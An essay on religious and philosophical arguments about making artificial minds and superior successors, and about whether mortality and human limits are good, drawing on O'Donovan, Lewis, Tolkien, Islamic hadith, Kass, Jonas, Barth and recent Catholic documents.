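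Edmund Furse believed that machines could in principle replicate human minds and that Christian theology could accommodate them. In *The Theology of Robots* (1986), he wondered whether people feel a kind of sibling rivalry towards the robot, afraid that this younger brother will supplant them in their jobs and also "in God's love". Several older brothers in Genesis have a similar fear, and some do lose their inheritance. But Christians do not usually think of God's love as a fixed quantity. In the parable of the prodigal son, the father tells the resentful elder brother that everything he has is his. Theology therefore has a ready answer to the fear about God's love, but not to the fear about jobs or about who will run the earth, because there are only so many jobs and one earth.

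Neither suggestion about motives refutes anyone's position, since an argument can still be sound when a person likes it because it flatters him. The religious case against making minds has to rest on something other than human rank, and several writers have tried to make such a case.

### Begotten or made

The most careful attempt is *Begotten or Made?* (1984), a book about human embryos that the Anglican moral theologian Oliver O'Donovan published when test-tube conception was new. The title comes from the Nicene Creed, which calls the Son of God "begotten, not made", meaning that he is everything the Father is. O'Donovan applied the distinction to human beings. He argued that the children we beget are like us. They share our nature and destiny, and we determine what they are only by being the same thing ourselves. Something we make is unlike us, since it originates in a human project, its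 maker's will is the law of its being, and it is at our disposal. He feared that people who came to think of conception as a kind of making would find it hard to regard the child as their equal.

Making or using a hammer does not wrong it. But if an engineer built a machine that was a person, that person would enter the world as someone's product, made for someone's purpose. O'Donovan's distinction explains what would be wrong with this even if the engineer were kind and the person flourished.

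Christians believe God made human beings, forming Adam from the dust in Genesis, so having a maker cannot be degrading in itself. O'Donovan's best answer to this difficulty is that God's will, unlike a fellow creature's, is a proper law for his creatures. An unbeliever can reject the claim about God and still accept that one creature's will is not a proper law for another. On this view a person should never be another person's artefact, and people who reject slavery already believe something close to that.

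The objection to manufacturing persons appears principled. It allows any number of ingenious tools, and it would condemn the manufacture of persons even in a society that had practiced it for centuries. It also applies whether or not the made mind is superior to ours. A made mind with the abilities of a small child would suffer the same wrong as a made genius, and might suffer it longer, since the genius would have a better chance of getting free.

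It is less certain that a maker must always have authority over what he makes. Paul writes in his letter to the Romans that God adopts human beings as his children, so in Christian teaching the relationship between maker and made can become kinship. Human makers could try to do the same by giving up control over a mind once it could use its freedom, though they would still have chosen its first desires far more completely than any parent can.

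Machine learning blurs the line between making and begetting a little. Shatzer (2021), in *Fake and Future “Humans”*, recalls a school trip on which his class programmed a robot to fetch an object, deciding how far it should go before each turn. In machine learning, programmers instead set up a process by which the system finds patterns in a large body of data, and they are often not sure how the result works. They therefore determine less of what the system is than a clockmaker determines of a clock, which may weaken the idea that the maker's will is the law of the thing's being. The system is still made rather than begotten, because it does not share the engineers' nature and they can still copy it, sell it or delete it.

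### Lewis's Conditioners

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, was concerned with who decides what the next generation will want. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that man's power over nature is really power that some people exercise over others, with nature as the instrument. Later generations therefore need not be stronger than earlier ones. If we leave our descendants wonderful machines but have also shaped the descendants themselves, we have already decided how they will use the machines.

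Lewis then imagined a generation that could make its descendants whatever it pleased, and he called its rulers the Conditioners. They would produce conscience in other people like any other commodity. Because they would be deciding which parts of civilisation's inherited moral law to keep, they would have to stand outside that law, which Lewis called the *Tao*. But outside it they would have no reason to prefer one conscience to another, and would be left with only their impulses, which come from heredity, digestion, the weather and so on. So nature, which they thought they had conquered, would govern them and through them everyone else.

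Lewis was thinking of eugenics and education, and his Conditioners had to work on children who already had a human nature that could resist them. The makers of an artificial mind don't face even that resistance. His remark about later generations applies especially to a superior successor, which could be far more capable than its makers and still be weak in Lewis's sense, because it would use its abilities for ends they had set.

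But he did not object to every way of forming a mind. He compared the old kind of teacher to grown birds teaching young ones to fly, and the new kind to a poultry-keeper, who shapes the birds for purposes they know nothing about. An engineer who taught a machine to be honest because she believed herself bound by honesty would be closer to the old kind, since she would be passing on a standard rather than inventing one. She would also have to leave the machine able to tell her when she had misunderstood that standard.

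Lewis says he is not arguing for God here, and he collects examples of the *Tao* from Babylonian, Chinese, Norse and other sources. An unbeliever can therefore use the argument. But someone who thinks all values are human inventions cannot use it against AI laboratories, because on Lewis's account he is already in the Conditioners' position.

### "Give life to what you have created"

According to sayings of Muhammad in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, which Sunni Muslims trust above all others, people who make images will be punished on the Day of Resurrection and told to give life to what they have created, which they will be unable to do. In a related saying, God asks who does greater wrong than someone who sets out to create as he creates, and challenges such people to create a single grain.

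When a man who made pictures for a living asked Muhammad's cousin Ibn Abbas for advice, Ibn Abbas told him to paint trees and other things that have no soul. Jurists have generally been strictest about statues of people and animals. Many allow children's dolls, because Muhammad's young wife Aisha had some. Modern scholars disagree about photographs.

The offence in the hadith is imitating God's work without being able to complete it, and a lifeless statue is the plainest example. A machine that really had a mind would fit the hadith less well. A Muslim would say that God had given it life, as the Qur'an says he did when Jesus shaped a bird from clay and breathed into it. Jesus did what the image-makers do, but he had God's permission. The question for engineers would then be whether they have it too, and nothing in the hadith suggests that they do.

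Read literally, the ban on making images applies more readily to a humanoid robot than to a program running on servers, which doesn't depict anything. The ban also doesn't depend on how intelligent the object is, so a carved sheep would violate it, but a machine with superhuman mathematical ability might not if it were housed in a plain metal box.

### Aulë's dwarves

J. R. R. Tolkien, a Catholic and a friend of Lewis, thought that people make things because God made them in the image of a maker. He called this sub-creation, and used the idea mainly to defend the right to invent imaginary worlds. But *The Silmarillion* (1977) includes a story about making minds that anticipates most of the difficulties.

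Aulë is one of the powers who govern the world under Ilúvatar, its creator. He wants pupils to whom he can teach his crafts and cannot wait for the elves and humans Ilúvatar intends to create, so he secretly makes the first seven dwarves in a hall under the mountains. Ilúvatar asks him why he has attempted something beyond his power and authority. Aulë can give the dwarves only what is his, so they move when he thinks of moving them and stand idle when his mind is elsewhere. Aulë replies that he wanted beings other than himself to love and teach, not such lordship. He adds that a child who copies his father's work in play isn't mocking him.

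Aulë then offers the dwarves to Ilúvatar and, in tears, raises his hammer to destroy them. They shrink from the blow and beg for mercy. Ilúvatar accepted the offer as soon as Aulë made it, and he points out that the dwarves could not do this unless they now had a life of their own. He adopts them but makes them sleep until the elves have awoken, since he will not let Aulë's impatience displace the children he had planned. He also foresees quarrels between the two families.

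Tolkien's story of Aulë separates issues that arguments about playing God usually run together, though a story cannot establish what God would do. Aulë is at fault for his secrecy and haste, and for exceeding his authority, but not for wanting companions. The dwarves themselves are not a mistake that someone must correct. They are puppets until God gives them independence, which is very close to what Aquinas would have said. Aulë escapes O'Donovan's objection because he gives up his claim to own them. The dwarves join the older creatures in the world without replacing them.

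Ilúvatar told Aulë that the Dwarves he had made now had a life of their own. An engineer about to destroy a machine that was pleading for mercy would have to work out for herself whether it was conscious.

### Created co-creators

Theologians arguing in favour of new technology most often use Philip Hefner's phrase for human beings, "created co-creators". In *The Human Factor* (1993), he says their purpose is to act freely to bring about the future that is most wholesome for the nature that gave birth to them, which includes the whole human community as well as the ecological world. People who borrow the phrase tend to leave out this purpose, which works as a test. A superior mind that helped humans and other living things to thrive would pass, but it is hard to see how a successor that ended the human community could.

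Peters adopts the phrase, but others distrust it. Shatzer reports that the bioethicist Jeffrey Bishop believes transhumanism rests on an account of reality alien to Christianity, and calls the language of co-creation a mask. Bishop is attacking enhancement, and whether his complaint also applies to artificial minds depends on what the people who use the phrase want. In the encyclical, Leo gives a cautious version of the idea, saying that in Christ people are "called to cooperate in the work of creation" and should not be mere observers of technological processes that limit their freedom.

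Calvin Mercer, a professor of religion at East Carolina University, goes furthest in *A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings* (2020). He considers part-machine humans, artificial superintelligence and copies of human brains running on computers. He argues that God would be creating all of these through humans, his created co-creators, just as he went on creating after the first chapters of Genesis, and that Christians should be ready to welcome them.

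Mercer's main evidence is a first-century dispute over whether Gentile converts had to be circumcised. Some early Christians said they did, because God's covenant with Abraham required it. Paul insisted that faith in God's grace was enough, and the church eventually agreed. Mercer concludes that Christianity can admit a new category of believer without demanding a particular kind of body. He supports this with Pope Francis's remark in 2014 that he would baptise Martians if they asked, and with the theologian Paul Tillich's view that God might become incarnate separately for other worlds.

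Mercer admits that a robot is "a far cry" from a Gentile, whom everyone in the dispute knew to be human. Paul was removing a barrier within a single family that he traced back to Adam. So the precedent shows that Christians have changed their minds about bodies, but it does not show that they could do without a shared humanity. Mercer also leaves open whether such beings would have free will, or would be fallen like humans and in need of redemption.

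Even if Mercer is right on every point, he has shown only that a church should welcome such minds once they exist, not that anyone may make them. The Catholic Church, for example, baptises children whose conception it condemns. The argument that "God is doing the creating" also applies too widely, because by the same reasoning God works through the people who build weapons. Mercer doesn't rely on it alone, since he accepts that powerful technology in irresponsible hands causes great suffering and says that he has not addressed the ethical questions.

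In Romans 11, Paul describes the Gentiles as wild branches that God has grafted onto an olive tree. He reminds these newcomers that the root supports them, and warns them not to boast over the older branches. He was writing about adding people and did not expect the Gentiles to replace Israel.

### Minds that already outrank us

Christians who believe in angels cannot object to superior minds as such. Aquinas describes angels as intellects without bodies that grasp at once what humans have to work out in steps, and he ranks the human intellect below that of even the lowest angel. Angels also differ among themselves, and in Question 45 he says that a higher angel enlightens a lower one.

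The New Testament writers evidently did not think this superiority gave angels a right to rule. According to the Letter to the Hebrews, angels are spirits whom God sends to serve the people who will inherit salvation, and he has not given angels control of the world to come. Paul tells the Corinthians that they will judge angels. So Christians already believe in greater minds that live alongside lesser ones and do not inherit from them. Anyone who argues that the most intelligent beings ought to take over has to explain why intelligence gives them the right.

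Muslims also believe in angels but have long disagreed about whether angels rank above human beings. In the second chapter of the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he is about to place on earth a *khalifa*, a word that can mean deputy or successor. They ask whether he will put a creature there that will do harm and shed blood, when they already praise him. God teaches Adam the names of all things, which the angels do not know, and then orders the angels to bow to Adam. They obey, but Iblis, the Qur'an's devil, refuses. Elsewhere in the Qur'an he says he is better than Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay.

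The Qur'an condemns Iblis for arrogance when he refuses to bow to Adam, a newcomer, because Adam is made of clay. Someone who welcomes artificial successors could compare Iblis to people who reject artificial minds for what they are made of. But God appointed Adam and commanded the others to accept him, so Iblis was disobeying God, while a person who refuses to bow to a machine disobeys only its makers. Still, a Muslim who objected to artificial minds *merely* because they were silicon would be reasoning uncomfortably like Iblis.

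Belief in angels also gives believers a reason for caution. In Christian teaching some angels fell, and Aquinas thought their first sin was pride. The devil's intellect is far greater than any human's, but it did not keep him good. Christians therefore have no excuse for assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine will work out how to be kind. This reason for caution would still apply in a world full of such machines.

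The example of angels shows that greater minds may exist, but not that lesser minds may produce them. Aquinas denies that an angel can make another angel, let alone that a human can. Parents and teachers are the ordinary examples of people who bring greater minds into the world, but O'Donovan would say that neither makes those minds.

### Building a mind and trusting it as a god

If making a superior mind isn't itself wrong, the danger may lie in how people treat it. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence published under Pope Francis, calls it idolatry to substitute something of human making for God. It observes that some people are turning to AI in search of meaning, and says that AI may be more seductive than the speechless idols mocked in Psalm 115 because it can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so". The note warns people against turning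 to AI as an "Other" greater than themselves with which to share their lives and responsibilities. According to the note, people who do this are really worshipping humanity, because human minds made the system and it was trained on human writings.

They cite the Book of Wisdom to show that the worshipper is mistaken. According to the book, no man can form a god like himself, and the maker, though mortal, is better than the objects he worships because he has life and they never have. This is a good argument about today's machines if they are lifeless, but it would be a bad one against a machine that was alive and knew more than its maker.

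In biblical terms, worshipping an artificial mind would be idolatry even if it were far more intelligent than we are, because no creature deserves worship. At the end of the Book of Revelation, John falls down to worship the angel who has been showing him visions. The angel tells him to stop, says that he is only a fellow servant, and tells him to worship God. John was wrong to worship the angel even though it was alive, intelligent and much greater than he was.

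In the Book of Numbers, God tells Moses to make a bronze serpent and put it on a pole, so that Israelites with snakebites can look at it and live. Centuries later, according to the Second Book of Kings, King Hezekiah broke it in pieces because people were burning incense to it. Moses was not an idolater for making it. Similarly, a machine that cured diseases would not be an idol until people began treating its word as final. But a maker who designed it to attract that kind of devotion, or who profited from the devotion and did nothing to stop it, would share the fault.

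In *AI's Builders Are Both Arrogant and Afraid*, the Catholic writer Leah Libresco Sargeant (2026) argues that idolaters want too little as well as too much. She says the builders of Babel wanted to reach the sky without meeting anyone there, and so they wanted a god "small enough to be safer than the True God". Her modern example is a woman with an AI boyfriend, who told her son that she never has to pick up the boyfriend's socks and can turn him off when she doesn't want to deal with him. Sargeant still thinks that a software engineer, like an artist, can take on ambitious work without losing sight of a God larger than himself, and she cites Leo's praise of Antoni Gaudí's vast basilica in Barcelona.

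By her standard, the chatbot is much more of an idol than an independent superior mind would be, because nobody could switch such a mind off when it became tiresome, and it might make demands. *Antiqua et nova* raises nearly the opposite worry, that people will look up to the machine and hand over their responsibilities to it. The two temptations can coexist, and one company could sell products that encourage both. They are reasons against particular ways of living with such a mind, but not against building it.

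The harder cases lie between ordinary trust and worship. People trust pilots and surgeons with their lives without being accused of idolatry, partly because the trust covers one task and passengers can sue. Peters thinks that human beings must set a machine's purposes, and that choosing its highest good is a religious act. He also quotes a writer who expects "an entirely new species of gods" after machine intelligence takes off. On Peters's account, people who asked a machine to cure cancer would be using it, but people who asked it to decide what human life is for, and bound themselves to the answer, would be doing something a biblical prophet would recognise as idolatry. Leaving the world to a successor fits that description only if people do it because they regard the successor as beyond question, and they could instead hand on the world with misgivings, as most dying people do.

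### If the machines do understand

All of this depends on what the machines are. In paragraph 99 of the encyclical, Leo denies that present AI systems understand or experience anything. In the passage about cooperating with creation, he makes the wider claim that computers, "however sophisticated", will never be able to produce a heart capable of self-giving or a conscience that can tell right from wrong.

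The first of these claims is about existing machines, so new evidence about them could count for or against it. The second covers every computer anybody could build, so it needs an argument about what computation is. Taken literally, the second claim is also compatible with Turing's reply. Aquinas would agree that no machine can create a conscience, but he would say that parents cannot create a rational soul either, and their children still have souls. To rule out a thinking machine, Leo would have to add that God never gives a mind to anything people have built, which is a claim about God's choices as much as about computers.

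Furse thought in 1986 that behaviour would settle whether a machine was conscious. We assume that other people are conscious because of how they act, so if a machine talked to us about its own thoughts and intentions, we would naturally credit it with consciousness too. A response in the same journal, *Edmund Furse’s ‘The Theology of Robots’*, questioned whether intelligence was the right criterion, and complained that there was no way to tell a machine that replicates human behaviour from one that merely simulates it. The complaint is stronger now that chatbots talk fluently about their thoughts after training on enormous quantities of human writing. That training makes their talk much weaker evidence of consciousness than it would have been from the machine Furse imagined, though it isn't evidence that they lack consciousness.

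If Leo is right that no machine will ever have an inner life, O'Donovan's objection no longer applies, because the engineers have made only tools, and tools are properly at our disposal. Lewis's worry about the Conditioners doesn't apply either, because there is nobody to condition. The psalmist's mockery of idols still holds, although these idols can produce speech, because there is no mind behind it. The objection to coexistence becomes mostly a matter of ordinary prudence. But the objection to replacement becomes overwhelming, because the successors would not be minds, and the earth would pass to machines that could neither love their neighbours nor praise God.

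If he is wrong, the companies would be manufacturing persons, copying them, selling their labour and deleting them, and O'Donovan's complaint would describe a practice already under way. In Genesis, God condemns Cain for killing Abel, whom neither brother had made. Believers would have to ask whether deleting a person made by humans was the same offence. The argument from Wisdom would fail, although the ban on worship would remain. Replacing humanity would be harder to condemn, because something that mattered would survive.

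So the Vatican's denial removes the strongest religious reason against *making* such beings but supplies the strongest reason against letting them replace humans. An opponent can combine the two reasons into a dilemma. If the machines are not persons, nobody should leave them the world, and if they are persons, nobody should have manufactured them. This argument is fair, but it does not rule out making superior tools that are not persons, or persons whose makers give up every claim to own them.

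Nobody can yet tell which alternative is true, so some writers recommend acting on the chance that we are wrong. Shatzer cites the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that if we have any reason to think an AI is conscious, we should give it the rights we would give other sentient beings, and that we should be very careful not to create consciousness at all. Her reasoning is not theological, but it leads to much the same restraint as O'Donovan's. A believer who accepted paragraph 99 could still follow her advice, because Leo's judgement there concerns the machines of 2026, and companies are already building the next ones.

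## Are mortality and limits good for human beings?

If forgetting, illness and death are only defects, then successors without them would be an improvement on us, and leaving the world to those successors would look more like a repair than a loss. Many theologians answer that limits are partly good for the people who have them, though this is harder to say of death than of most other limits. Paul calls death "the last enemy" in 1 Corinthians 15:26, and Christians have never agreed on how it could also be a blessing.

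### Did God mean people to die?

In Genesis 2, God warns Adam that he will die on the day he eats from the tree of the knowledge of good and evil. Adam eats, so death looks like his punishment. Paul reads the story this way in Romans 5, where he says that death entered the world through sin, and the Book of Wisdom says that God did not make death.

But Adam doesn't die on the day he eats the fruit, and according to Genesis 5 he lives to 930. God tells him that he will return to the ground because he came from it and is dust. God then sends the couple out of the garden to stop them eating from the tree of life and living for ever. Immortal people would not have needed such a tree. A reader can therefore conclude that humans were always going to die unless something prevented it, and that Adam and Eve lost access to the tree that could have.

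Athanasius, the fourth-century bishop of Alexandria, combined the two readings in *On the Incarnation*. He held that humans are mortal by nature, because God made them out of nothing and they tend to return to it. God also gave them a share in his Word, which would have prevented this decay as long as they kept him in mind. When they turned away from him, they fell back into their natural condition.

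Aquinas held much the same view and compared the body to a blade. A smith chooses iron because it is hard and takes an edge, and he puts up with the rust, which he would prevent if he could. The human soul needs a body with senses, and any such body eventually breaks down. God, unlike the smith, could prevent the decay, and did so by a gift that humans lost through the first sin.

Athanasius and Aquinas held that death is natural to human beings and also a loss, so people can quote them on either side of the question, though neither thought death was good. A council of African bishops at Carthage in 418 condemned the view that Adam would have died whether or not he sinned. The current Catholic catechism teaches that God had destined human beings not to die, although their nature is mortal, so a Catholic who praises death as part of God's original plan contradicts it.

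Some early Christian writers saw mercy in death. Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyons, thought that God kept Adam from the tree of life out of pity, so that he would not remain a sinner for ever. Ambrose of Milan, preaching after his brother's death, said that God gave death as a remedy, because immortality without grace would be more of a burden than a blessing. Benedict XVI quoted Ambrose with approval in his 2007 encyclical on hope.

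Ambrose saw death as a remedy because it puts an end to wickedness. A tyrant who could not die, for example, could go on doing wrong forever. This is probably the older tradition's best argument against a technology of endless life. But it does not show that limits are good in themselves, because a remedy is good only for someone who is ill, and Ambrose expected that the saints in heaven would no longer need this one.

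### A limit older than death

Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the Lutheran pastor whom the Nazis executed in 1945, lectured on Genesis 1–3 in Berlin in the winter of 1932–33 and published the lectures as *Creation and Fall*. He was struck that the forbidden tree stands in the middle of the garden. He took it to mark the limit that comes with being a creature who receives life from God, which greater power cannot move. People usually look for their limits at the edge, where their strength or tools give out, and Bonhoeffer associated that edge with technology and with what is possible. Adam at first knows the limit in the middle as grace, and in Eve he meets it as another person, whom he can love but cannot absorb into himself.

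Bonhoeffer interpreted the death threatened in Eden as a change in how Adam lives. After the fall Adam goes on living, but he now *has* to live, out of his own resources, so life has become a demand rather than a gift. A person could be dead in this sense for ten thousand years while in perfect health.

In Bonhoeffer's account, Adam has a limit at the centre of his existence before anyone dies, so that limit does not depend on mortality. A drug that doubled the human lifespan would move only the limit at the edge. A person breaks the limit at the centre by acting as if nobody else had a claim on him, which he can do with or without new technology. Unbelievers can accept that other people have a claim on us, though for Bonhoeffer this makes sense only because God made both us and them.

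The Swiss Reformed theologian Karl Barth gave the fullest modern defence of a limited span, in section 47 of his *Church Dogmatics* (volume III/2, 1948). He takes seriously the protest that people have to live with God and with one another, and that no given number of years seems enough for this. He replies that endless time would bring endless opportunities without any guarantee that one of them led to fulfilment, so a person who had it might go on wanting for ever. Barth calls our time "allotted" because God gives it, and he holds that God is also there before it begins and after it ends.

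Barth thinks that death as people meet it is a sign of God's judgement, and that they are right to fear it. He distinguishes this from simply having an end, and his argument is that Jesus was free of sin and could still die. If a sinless person could die, being able to die cannot itself be a result of sin. A follower of Athanasius could answer that Christ, to save people, took on human nature in the mortal condition to which sin had returned it. In that case his death shows how far he was willing to go to save them, but not whether God originally intended human beings to die.

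### Leon Kass on the goods of mortality

Barth's argument is for believers, but Leon Kass, a physician who taught at the University of Chicago, tried to argue from "natural reason", leaving aside any life after death. He gave the argument as a lecture in Jerusalem in May 2000, and First Things published it as *L’Chaim and Its Limits*, after the Jewish toast "to life". Kass, who is Jewish, had noticed that Jewish speakers on medical ethics nearly always favoured more life, and a professor at a rabbinical seminary had told him that Judaism would welcome the pursuit of bodily immortality.

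Kass begins by asking how many extra years people want. Most advocates say only a few. Almost anybody would welcome ten more healthy years, and then another five, and nobody can name a principle for where to stop. Kass concludes that the wish for a little more is really a wish never to grow old and die. He then lists four goods that he thinks people owe to mortality.

1. Interest. Twenty more years would not bring proportionally more pleasure. Kass doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 per cent more tennis, and wonders what would be left to do for someone who had already run Microsoft for a quarter of a century.
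2. Seriousness. People pursue worthwhile things because they know that time is short. Homer's gods, who have no deadline, live frivolously and watch the mortals for entertainment.
3. Beauty and love. Mortals make beautiful objects that will outlast them, and love things more for knowing that they will pass. Kass asks how deeply one deathless human could love another.
4. Virtue. Only a mortal can give his life, in battle or by spending his years on something better than survival. "The immortals cannot be noble."

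He claims only that it is good for us to be beings who must die. He sees no virtue in the death of a child, or in anyone's particular death. These views are consistent. In the same way, a deadline can help everyone in a writing class, even though each student would be glad of another week when the day arrives.

Kass also claims that a deathless human being would no longer be human, so a person who chose deathlessness would gain a great good only by becoming someone else. According to Bioethics Today's *Living Forever as Leon Kass*, he begs the important question of why a technology that let people be human for longer should threaten their humanity. The objection to this argument is fair, because Kass needs to show when more of the same life becomes a different kind of life, and tennis players given an extra twenty years would plainly still be human.

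He is more persuasive when he argues that people who long for immortality really want wholeness, wisdom or the presence of God, which no number of additional years would supply. Barth and Ambrose would agree. But it follows only that a longer life would not be enough. It could still be good, just as bread is good even though it doesn't satisfy the longing for God.

### What can die and what must die

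Kass's argument requires a distinction drawn by one of his teachers, the German-born Jewish philosopher Hans Jonas. In *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*, the Portuguese version of a lecture he gave in Amsterdam in 1991, Jonas (2009) points out that a mortal being *can* die at any moment and *must* die in the end. He considers the constant possibility of death a burden and its final necessity a blessing.

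Jonas explains the burden of mortality through metabolism. A stone stays the same stone without doing anything, but an animal stays the same animal only by continually taking in and expelling matter. If a biologist examined an animal twice, a long time apart, and found exactly the same particles in it, he would conclude that it had died soon after his first visit. Living things therefore have to keep themselves alive from moment to moment, and they can fail. Jonas suspects that value entered the universe with organisms, because they were the first matter to feel, and nothing can be important to a being that has nothing to lose. *The Burden that Makes us Feel* (2026) calls metabolism, as Jonas understands it, a "needy freedom".

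Feeling includes pain, and Jonas thinks the pessimists are probably right that misery has outweighed happiness in human history. But he gives the views of the unlucky double weight on whether life has been worth it, and observes that even they very seldom choose to end their lives.

In a passage that *Darwin's Jews* (Manchester Jewish Studies) reprints, Jonas calls mortality "the very condition" of separate selfhood and concludes that it is "unreasonable to demand" immortality for selves. If his account of metabolism is right, a self must be able to die, but it doesn't follow that a self must die at ninety. Jonas himself mentions that some fish, sea anemones and bivalves apparently don't age and die only of outside causes, which suggests that a mortal creature need not have a fixed lifespan.

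Jonas's argument that mortality is a blessing has to stand by itself. It starts from Jonathan Swift's Struldbruggs, the immortals whom Gulliver envies until he learns that they go on getting older. Jonas thinks their decrepitude makes them a poor test, so he imagines that scientists have kept everyone's body vigorous. He argues that the brain could still hold only so much. A person who lived without limit would have to either periodically erase his past, and lose his identity with it, or keep his past and have no room for the present.

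Jonas adds that in old age he could still be moved by the paintings and poems he had grown old with, but that contemporary art had become foreign to him. He was relieved to know that this estrangement would not keep growing forever.

The dilemma is less strict than it looks. Most adults have forgotten nearly everything that happened to them when they were ten, but nobody thinks they have become other people, because they forgot gradually and always kept something from one stage to the next. A life of two thousand years might be continuous in the same way, though a person near the end of it would know very little about its beginning. It is hard to say whether that counts as survival, but the question doesn't arise for a life of a hundred and fifty years.

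### Making room for the young

Jonas also argues that mortality is good for humanity as a whole. He borrows the word "natality" from his friend Hannah Arendt to describe how people are always being born into a world where others have long lived, so there is always someone to see things for the first time and ask about what their elders have stopped noticing. Kass thinks that most people "go to sleep long before our deaths", having seen it all. He believes that the wish to stay young is hostile to children in principle, because children will take one's place. Mere Orthodoxy's *From Death Unto Life* reports that a writer named Cohen similarly suspects a connection between the denial of death and the refusal of children.

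The Anglican theologian Ephraim Radner, in *A Time to Keep* (2016), holds that God gives human life a shape. People are born to parents, grow up, work, perhaps marry and raise children, age and die, and by passing through these stages they learn what it is to be creatures. He thinks the rise in life expectancy over the last two centuries has made this shape hard to see. In earlier times, according to *Mortality*, in First Things, people associated death with infancy at least as much as with old age, and reaching old age was "a modest victory over death". Gilbert Meilaender, a Lutheran ethicist, is more ambivalent in *Should We Live Forever?* (2013). He thinks love of life makes it reasonable to want more years, but that parents and teachers also have to give themselves to people who will outlast them.

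Arithmetic supports Jonas here. In a population of constant size, the number of births each year equals the population divided by the average lifespan. A stable town of 80,000 people who live for 80 years has 1,000 births a year. If they lived for 1,000 years, it would have 80. As long as the earth has limited room, people cannot have both long lives and many children.

This defence of mortality depends on death more directly than any of the others, but it shows the least about whether death is good for the person who dies. Jonas saw this gap, and imagined someone who was grateful for humanity's constant renewal but asked to be exempt from it. Granting one such request would do no harm, but if everyone were exempt, the town would have no more children.

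### Which of these goods need death?

Ending ageing would not make anybody immortal. A person whose risk of dying stayed at one in a thousand every year would live for a thousand years on average, but could still die in any of them. That person would still carry what Jonas calls the burden of mortality, the constant possibility of death, and would lack only the fixed span. We can test each defence of mortality by asking whether the good it describes would survive if people no longer aged but still died from accidents and infections.

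The virtue and beauty that Kass ties to mortality could exist without human aging. A woman who did not age could still give her life for her child, and she would be giving up more than a mother does now. Flowers would still wither even if the people looking at them did not. Kass illustrates nobility with Odysseus, who refuses the nymph Calypso's offer of immortality because he wants to go home to Penelope. But Calypso is offering immortality without Penelope, so his refusal shows how much he loves his wife but doesn't show whether he would have accepted immortality with her.

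It is harder to judge whether people need mortality to take life seriously. An ageless father still could not relive his daughter's fourth birthday, and a friend who had betrayed him could not undo it, so many occasions would remain unrepeatable. But many people finish a book or make peace with a brother because they think time is running out. Kass allows that the desire to understand and the best friendships may not need this spur. He treats them as rare exceptions, but for many people they are among the main reasons to live, so the concession weakens his argument more than he admits.

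| Defence of limits | What it depends on | Would the end of ageing destroy the good? |
|---|---|---|
| Bonhoeffer: the limit at the centre | Being a creature among others | No |
| Barth: allotted time | A life that ends, at whatever length | No |
| Kass: interest | Pleasures that wear out | For some people |
| Kass: seriousness | Chances that don't return | Partly |
| Kass: beauty and love | Things that pass away | No |
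| Kass: virtue | Having something to lose | No |
| Jonas: selfhood | Being able to die | No |
| Jonas: memory | A mind that fills up | Yes, after a very long time |
| Jonas, Kass and Radner: generations | Older people leaving | Yes, unless the population can keep growing |
| Ambrose: death as remedy | Sin | Yes, while people remain sinful |

### If the dead are to rise

Christians expect to be raised to a life without death. In Luke's Gospel, Jesus says that those who rise cannot die any more, and Paul tells the Corinthians that the mortal body will put on immortality. Many Jews have the same hope. The Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic law code, denies a share in the world to come to anyone who says that the Torah does not teach the resurrection of the dead, and the main daily prayer praises God for reviving the dead. Kass is right that the Torah celebrates this life, but the rabbis also taught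 that the dead will rise.

He can fairly set the afterlife aside in an argument from natural reason. But some of his claims are about immortal beings in general, and a believer cannot accept those. If immortals cannot be noble, neither can the saints in heaven. If immortal people would love one another only shallowly, Paul was wrong that love never ends. Homer's gods are frivolous because Homer made them so, and the God of the Bible is immortal without being frivolous.

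So a Christian who defends mortality has to explain why endless life would be good for people after the resurrection but bad for them now. Ambrose answers that the risen will no longer be sinners. Meilaender answers that life with God differs in kind from this life, so nobody could reach it by living longer. The International Theological Commission accordingly criticizes "immanent immortality", an endless life that people would secure for themselves within this world. It also teaches that grace overcomes finitude, presumably meaning what is painful about it, since the risen will still be creatures.

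The generations argument also survives in a limited form. In Luke, Jesus says that the risen do not marry because they cannot die. Luke seems to have understood, as the arithmetic of the town shows, that births are unnecessary where nobody dies. Radner's pattern of birth, work and death can therefore be good for the present age without being good for ever.

Barth avoids the problem by changing what people hope for. He wrote that man as such has no beyond and does not need one, "for God is his beyond". On his account, in eternal life God takes up the life a person has already lived, from beginning to end, and gives it a share in his own eternity, rather than adding a further period after death. Resurrection then doesn't conflict with a limited span. But this account has a serious difficulty, because a girl who dies of malaria at two has only two years for God to take up, and more life seems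 to be exactly what she lacks.

### Limits and medicine

Leo XIV's encyclical on AI is the most prominent recent statement in praise of human limits. According to Deseret News (2026), Leo urges technologists and politicians to embrace human limitations and weaknesses "without considering them an error to be corrected". He writes in paragraph 118 that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them" (quoted in Religion News Service, *In his first encyclical Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity*, 2026). He adds that to live without limitations would ultimately mean not being human. He accuses transhumanists of wanting to overcome limitations that include illness, disability, old age and vulnerability.

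Illness is an awkward item on that list because Leo's Church runs thousands of hospitals. But Leo writes "often," and his sentence requires only that something good can come through a limit that is not good in itself. People do become more patient through illness, or closer to those who nurse them, and it can still be right to cure them. A prisoner may also learn patience in his cell, but that is no reason to keep him there. The other items differ from illness and from one another. Many disabled people deny that their disability is a misfortune, and being vulnerable to other people seems to be part of loving them.

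The Commission rejects any attempt to "censor natural fragility" and trust only in technology, but it also says that people must not resign themselves to all the fragilities of life. It wants people to live in the tension between finite and infinite, and it sees even despair as an attempt to escape that tension.

None of the defenders of limits opposes medicine. Barth, in a later volume, described sickness as a sign of the chaos that threatens creation and thought people should resist it. Kass cites the Jewish rule that one must break the Sabbath to save a life. Jonas says civilisation has a duty to fight premature death everywhere, and its causes, hunger, disease and war. He adds that mortality can be called a blessing only after a person has had a full life.

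All of this relies on distinguishing premature death from death in due time, and these writers have trouble saying when death is due. Kass speaks of "the measure of man's days", but remarks that people once thought the natural span was seventy years and now know it to be ninety. The Bible gives no single figure. A psalmist gives seventy or eighty years, but several men in the early chapters of Genesis live past nine hundred, and Isaiah, describing the world that God will make, says that anyone who dies at a hundred will count as young. Christians can hardly object to postponing death as such, because Jesus raised Lazarus, who presumably died again later.

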